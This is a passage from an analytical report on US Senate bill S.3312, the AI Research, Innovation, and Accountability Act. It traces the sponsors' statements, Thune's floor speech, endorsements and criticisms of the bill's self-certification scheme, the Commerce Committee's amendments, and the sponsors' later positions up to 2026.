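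The two approaches also differed less than they seemed to, since Thune had sought comments and revised his draft. Schumer consulted more widely, inviting unions and civil rights groups as well as companies to his forums, but the participants had no bill to respond to. A draft gives people specific wording to object to, which may be why Thune's consultation produced a text within months. But the sponsors also committed to sorting AI by use before Schumer's group had finished hearing the arguments for other methods.

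By May 2024 Schumer's position was close to that of the bill's sponsors. He told reporters that the Senate would not wait for legislation covering "every aspect of AI and society" and that whatever was ready first should go forward (Axios, *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report*, 2024). His top priority was election bills, and Klobuchar was already leading legislation on that subject, so she had reason to support both his process and S.3312.

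### Whether a leader's group or a committee should write the law

All six sponsors of S.3312 came from a single committee, while Schumer's group worked across the Senate. This difference suggests a dispute over who should write AI law, though neither Thune nor Klobuchar described it that way to Politico.

Schumer's plan was ambiguous. He had promised both to keep committees in the lead and to work towards "comprehensive legislation", and he did not explain in June who would combine the committees' work into one bill. Rounds told Communications Daily in January 2024 that leaving the work to committees had been the intent "from day one". The Washington Times called the same arrangement a shift from Schumer's original process, after Young said at a public event that it was "fair to say" the Senate would produce several AI bills instead of one major bill. Both accounts have some support, since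 the committees were always part of the plan but the idea of a single large bill faded.

The plan for a big AI package faded gradually. In February, Young expected committees to write separate bills that the Senate would then bundle into one package, according to Nextgov's *Senate committees to start marking up AI bills soon, senator says* (2024). In March he said the Senate was "not ready" for a comprehensive bill and suggested that the annual defence bill might carry some AI proposals, according to Washington Technology's *Lawmakers eye 2025 defense bill for AI proposals* (2024). By the time the roadmap came out, Schumer no longer planned a big package.

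The roadmap left legislation to the committees. It addressed nearly every legislative proposal to "the relevant committees", and the group said it had meant to "complement" their work because AI did not fit within any one committee's subjects. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, Schumer said he had urged the chairs to approve AI bills and send them to the full Senate. The Commerce Committee approved S.3312 eleven weeks after the roadmap's release. Schumer's encouragement may have helped, but the committee had its own reasons to act, and Cantwell had already said in January that she expected it to advance AI legislation.

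Thune was himself majority leader by 2026, when he held talks on AI legislation with Klobuchar and Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman. Klobuchar still wanted to move quickly and told Gold it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait". When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

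## What was said at the launch, and how it held up

On 15 November 2023, Sen. John Thune's office announced S.3312 with a statement from each of the six sponsors. Each statement is at most four sentences long, but they describe the bill's purpose differently.

### The six statements

All six senators wanted some safeguards for AI, and Thune, Klobuchar, Wicker and Luján also praised its potential. Thune wanted rules that would protect consumers, help entrepreneurs and "limit government intervention". The bill gave the Commerce Department new powers over companies, so that last aim is odd unless he was comparing the bill with stricter laws that Congress might otherwise pass. Wicker feared that an "overly burdensome and reactive approach" would crush the technology. He was the only sponsor to call the bill "light-touch" that day, but reporters were already using the label, and FedScoop's *Klobuchar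 and Thune introduce foundational AI legislation* uses it in its first sentence.

Klobuchar and Luján focused more on the dangers. Klobuchar spoke of "serious risks" and called the bill "one important step of many". Luján promised "corporate accountability" and was the only sponsor to say specifically that companies would have to answer for AI.

Senators from both parties made some of the same points, however. Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wanted to protect Americans "without stifling our competitive edge", and Capito, a Republican, wanted accountability "without stifling the development of machine learning". Capito, like Klobuchar, also presented the bill as a first step.

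None of the six described a specific harm, though Klobuchar came closest by saying that critical infrastructure needed safeguards. Nobody mentioned tenants or job applicants whom software might wrongly reject, although the bill had a tier for such systems. Nobody mentioned self-certification either, which appears only in the summary that Thune's office printed below the statements. Press releases are often vague, and here the vagueness probably helped, since senators who wanted less regulation and senators who wanted more could support the same text.

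### Thune's floor speech

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate on 28 November, Thune (2023) made a fuller case for the bill and this time named a harm: people might be unable to tell whether information or an image was real. He thought this mattered little for an amusing meme but a good deal for someone trying to establish the facts, and he used it to justify the bill's notices about generative AI.

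He wanted to regulate AI the way the United States had regulated the internet. He credited the internet's rapid growth largely to the government's restraint and argued that similar restraint would keep the country ahead in AI. He offered no evidence that restraint was the main cause. The comparison also fits his bill poorly, because Congress never required websites in general to certify to a federal department that they met safety standards.

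Thune also argued that falling behind China would endanger national security, a subject none of the launch statements had raised. This was a reason to avoid slowing American companies down, but it had little to do with what the bill regulated, because both of its tiers excluded systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would use.

Much of the speech was about President Biden's executive order of 30 October. Thune had two main objections:

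- **Breadth.** He said the order let agencies regulate all AI systems, even the algorithms that recommend films on Netflix. This was an exaggeration. The order mostly told agencies to study AI and write guidance, and its best-known duty on companies applied only to developers of the most powerful models, who had to report their safety tests to the government.
- **Impermanence.** A new president could reverse the order, and Thune thought this uncertainty would discourage companies from expanding. He was right that it might not last. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then S.3312 had lapsed too, so Congress had not supplied the more durable rules that Thune wanted.

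Thune devoted one sentence to the European Union, accusing it of pressing forward with a "heavyhanded regulatory regime". European negotiators agreed on their AI Act less than two weeks later. It was heavier than S.3312, since it bans some uses of AI outright and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But it also sorts AI by risk and lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, so its basic method was closer to Thune's than his description suggested.

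Thune described his bill as a narrow response to the recent leap in foundation models' capabilities. Its definitions of the two tiers did not mention foundation models and could have covered a much older program that scored defendants for a court.

In his speech, Thune did not mention Schumer, whom he had used in September as his example of a senator likely to propose heavy-handed rules. Perhaps he no longer needed the example, since Biden's order gave him an actual document to criticise. He said that legislation of this size called for "regular order", the usual route through committee to the floor. This may have been a criticism of Schumer's forums, though he did not say so. He promised to work to have the Commerce Committee take up the bill "in the coming months", and the committee approved it eight months later.

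### Endorsements

A week after the launch, *Bipartisan group of senators introduce new AI transparency legislation* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, described S.3312 as apparently one of the first bills with actual text for regulating AI across industries. That text gave companies and advocates specific proposals to support or oppose.

Senator John Thune's office collected four statements supporting the bill in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. IBM's privacy chief had praised Thune's leadership in July, and its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, now endorsed the bill, calling it balanced and saying it would ensure "a level playing field for both open source and proprietary AI". R Street was less sure about open-source systems, because many people may change them and it is hard to know who would have to certify the result. The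 bill had no separate rule for open-source systems.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the bill but asked lawmakers to define high-risk AI by its use rather than by sector. Two fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supported it. In the fourth statement, the advocacy group China Tech Threat praised the committee's work without quite endorsing the bill.

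The Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, published its own statement approving of the bill's narrow targeting. BSA, which represents software companies, also published one on launch day, welcoming the bill as a step towards confronting "bias and discrimination", a harm that none of the six senators had named. BSA's *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023) also credited the bill with making both developers and users of AI assess their systems. The bill actually placed that duty on deployers, and mainly required developers to give them information.

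All these supporters came from industry, conservative think tanks or groups concerned with China. Thune's collection included no consumer or civil rights groups, which suggests that the sponsors were selling the bill mainly to people who worried about too much regulation. Their absence does not show that those groups opposed the bill, since Thune's office chose whom to include.

### Critics who feared overreach

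R Street called the bill a possible basis for "workable compromise", mainly because it built on NIST's voluntary framework instead of creating a new agency. But it feared that the bill could turn Commerce into a licensing regulator in practice, and it asked Congress to make clear that the bill was not meant to do this. It also suggested narrowing the bill's two tiers or relying more on voluntary standards.

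R Street also pointed out that some industry groups wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, which the bill did not provide. This weakened Thune's argument for a "nationwide approach", because under S.3312 a company could have faced federal certification and a different set of rules in every state.

Despite R Street's reservations, its analyst Adam Thierer strongly supported the bill at a later hearing on economic growth. Klobuchar said at the hearing that she was urging her Commerce colleagues to take it up, according to the R Street Institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*.

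A sharper objection came in launch week from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Omaar (2023), in *The AIRIA Bill Would Force the Commerce Department to Bite Off More*, praised the bill's light-touch approach in general but thought its certification plan was "jumping the gun". She argued that the plan borrowed a testing method from the military and applied it to fields with little in common. Commerce would have to write standards for software that predicts reoffending, software that manages a power grid and software that personalises school lessons. It would also have to decide what the standards were for, since trust might mean fairness in a courtroom and reliability in a power station. Omaar wanted policymakers to settle this before anyone wrote technical standards.

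This objection partly misreads the bill. The school software would not have needed a certificate, because education was in the lower tier, and Commerce could have written separate standards for different types of system. The point about goals is stronger, since the bill called only for "safe, secure, and transparent operations" and left Commerce to decide what that meant in each field. Thune claimed in his speech that the bill would not rush the country into regulation before it knew what needed regulating. The long wait for standards gave that claim some support, but the bill did commit Commerce to issuing some.

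### Critics who found self-certification too weak

The most detailed criticism from the other side came six months after the launch, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called S.3312 the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress and approved of its tiers. But it considered self-certification "woefully insufficient" as a long-term way to keep critical systems safe, because companies with a profit motive would judge their own compliance and nobody outside would know whether they had met the standard. The institute wanted independent assessors to check compliance, and thought the three years allowed for the certification plan were long enough to set up such a system.

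The institute compared critical AI systems to aeroplanes, which manufacturers may not simply certify for themselves, while the sponsors' text followed the law on cars, which manufacturers do certify. The choice between these models depends partly on how much damage a single failure can do. A faulty car usually endangers the people in and around it, while faulty software in a power grid could affect millions, which favours the institute's comparison. But aviation has a specialised regulator with decades of experience, which still delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, and the Commerce Department had no comparable staff for AI.

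The institute also doubted that the penalties would deter anyone. It calculated that a $300,000 fine was about 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue, and it proposed fines that grew with a company's revenue. It objected to giving some violators 15 days to correct a violation before Commerce could penalise them, because a company could save money by ignoring the law until it received a notice. Companies could also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from their reports, so Commerce might not be able to tell whether a report was complete.

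The Future of Life Institute's other main concern was general-purpose AI, which can develop abilities its makers did not plan and be used in ways they did not intend. The Institute wanted every system more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known advanced model, to count as a critical-impact system. It also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to block a release when a company's report revealed an unacceptable risk.

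The institute understated its proposals when it called them "relatively minor amendments". Independent checks and a power to block releases would have brought the system close to licensing, which the sponsors had set out to avoid.

### The committee's version

The Commerce Committee had rewritten much of the bill by the time it voted on 31 July 2024. The reported text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), contains both versions in full.

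| | As introduced in 2023 | As approved in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | A combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm | Any one kind of serious harm, or a high probability of substantial harm |
| Threat to rights | A significant risk to constitutional rights | A violation of those rights or, for high-impact systems, of rights under other federal law |
| High-impact reports | Purpose, data, testing and monitoring | The same four subjects as a critical-impact risk assessment |
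| NIST's advice to agencies | Agencies could refuse it | Agencies must follow it in their oversight plans |
| Investigations | No express power | Commerce may investigate, including after a complaint |
| Maximum fine | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction | $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product |

Several of these changes addressed the critics' objections. The new test of significant risk resembled one the Future of Life Institute had proposed in May, though the committee may have arrived at it independently. Under the new test, a utility's grid software would have counted as a significant risk even if a large blackout was unlikely. The power to investigate gave Commerce a way to find violations that companies did not report, and the certification plan had to include a way to determine compliance. The committee also added government services to the high-impact uses and put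 labour representatives on the advisory committee.

The new wording on rights may have weakened the bill. A system that threatened rights but not safety would now fall into either tier only if it violated those rights. Few companies would admit to a violation before releasing a product, and a court might take years to decide. The committee also removed "fair with harmful bias managed" from the list of qualities that companies had to consider, and put compliance with the Constitution and federal law in its place. BSA had praised the bill for confronting harmful bias.

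The committee sided with the sponsors on the main dispute. It dropped the word "self" from the heading on certification, but companies would still have certified their own systems, and Commerce still could not have blocked a release over a report's contents. State laws remained in force. Hickenlooper and Capito had a separate bill before the committee that day on certifying outside evaluators of AI, but companies would have used those evaluators voluntarily.

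The committee approved S.3312 by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so individual members' votes were not recorded. *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), a statement by the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group that welcomed the result, described "nearly unanimous votes" on four AI bills, but one of them passed by 19 to 7. Cruz complained that several bills on the agenda were moving the country towards a more regulatory approach, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), which does not specify whether he meant S.3312.

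This version fitted Thune's aim of limiting government intervention less well than the original did, since it gave Commerce more power and agencies less choice. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), from his office, still repeated his launch statement almost word for word, along with the old summary, which mistakenly referred to a five-year plan. Thune now asked Schumer for a floor vote as soon as possible. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, the law firm Mintz considered passage unlikely with an election approaching. Baldwin and Lummis had joined as sponsors, making four from each party, but Cantwell did not formally report the bill until 18 December, about two weeks before it lapsed.

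### What the sponsors said later

Thune became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him the control over the Senate floor that he had wanted Schumer to use for the bill. He and Klobuchar do not appear to have reintroduced S.3312. On 30 July 2026, Klobuchar said that they would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026). Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 14 September 2026). He also said that "the threats are real" (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 23 September 2026).

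A Senate draft under negotiation that month, probably in the same talks, differed sharply from S.3312. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Thune is not known to have endorsed the blocking power, which his own bill had expressly denied to Commerce. But his remarks show that his attention had moved towards the most capable models, which the Future of Life Institute had criticised S.3312 for leaving out.
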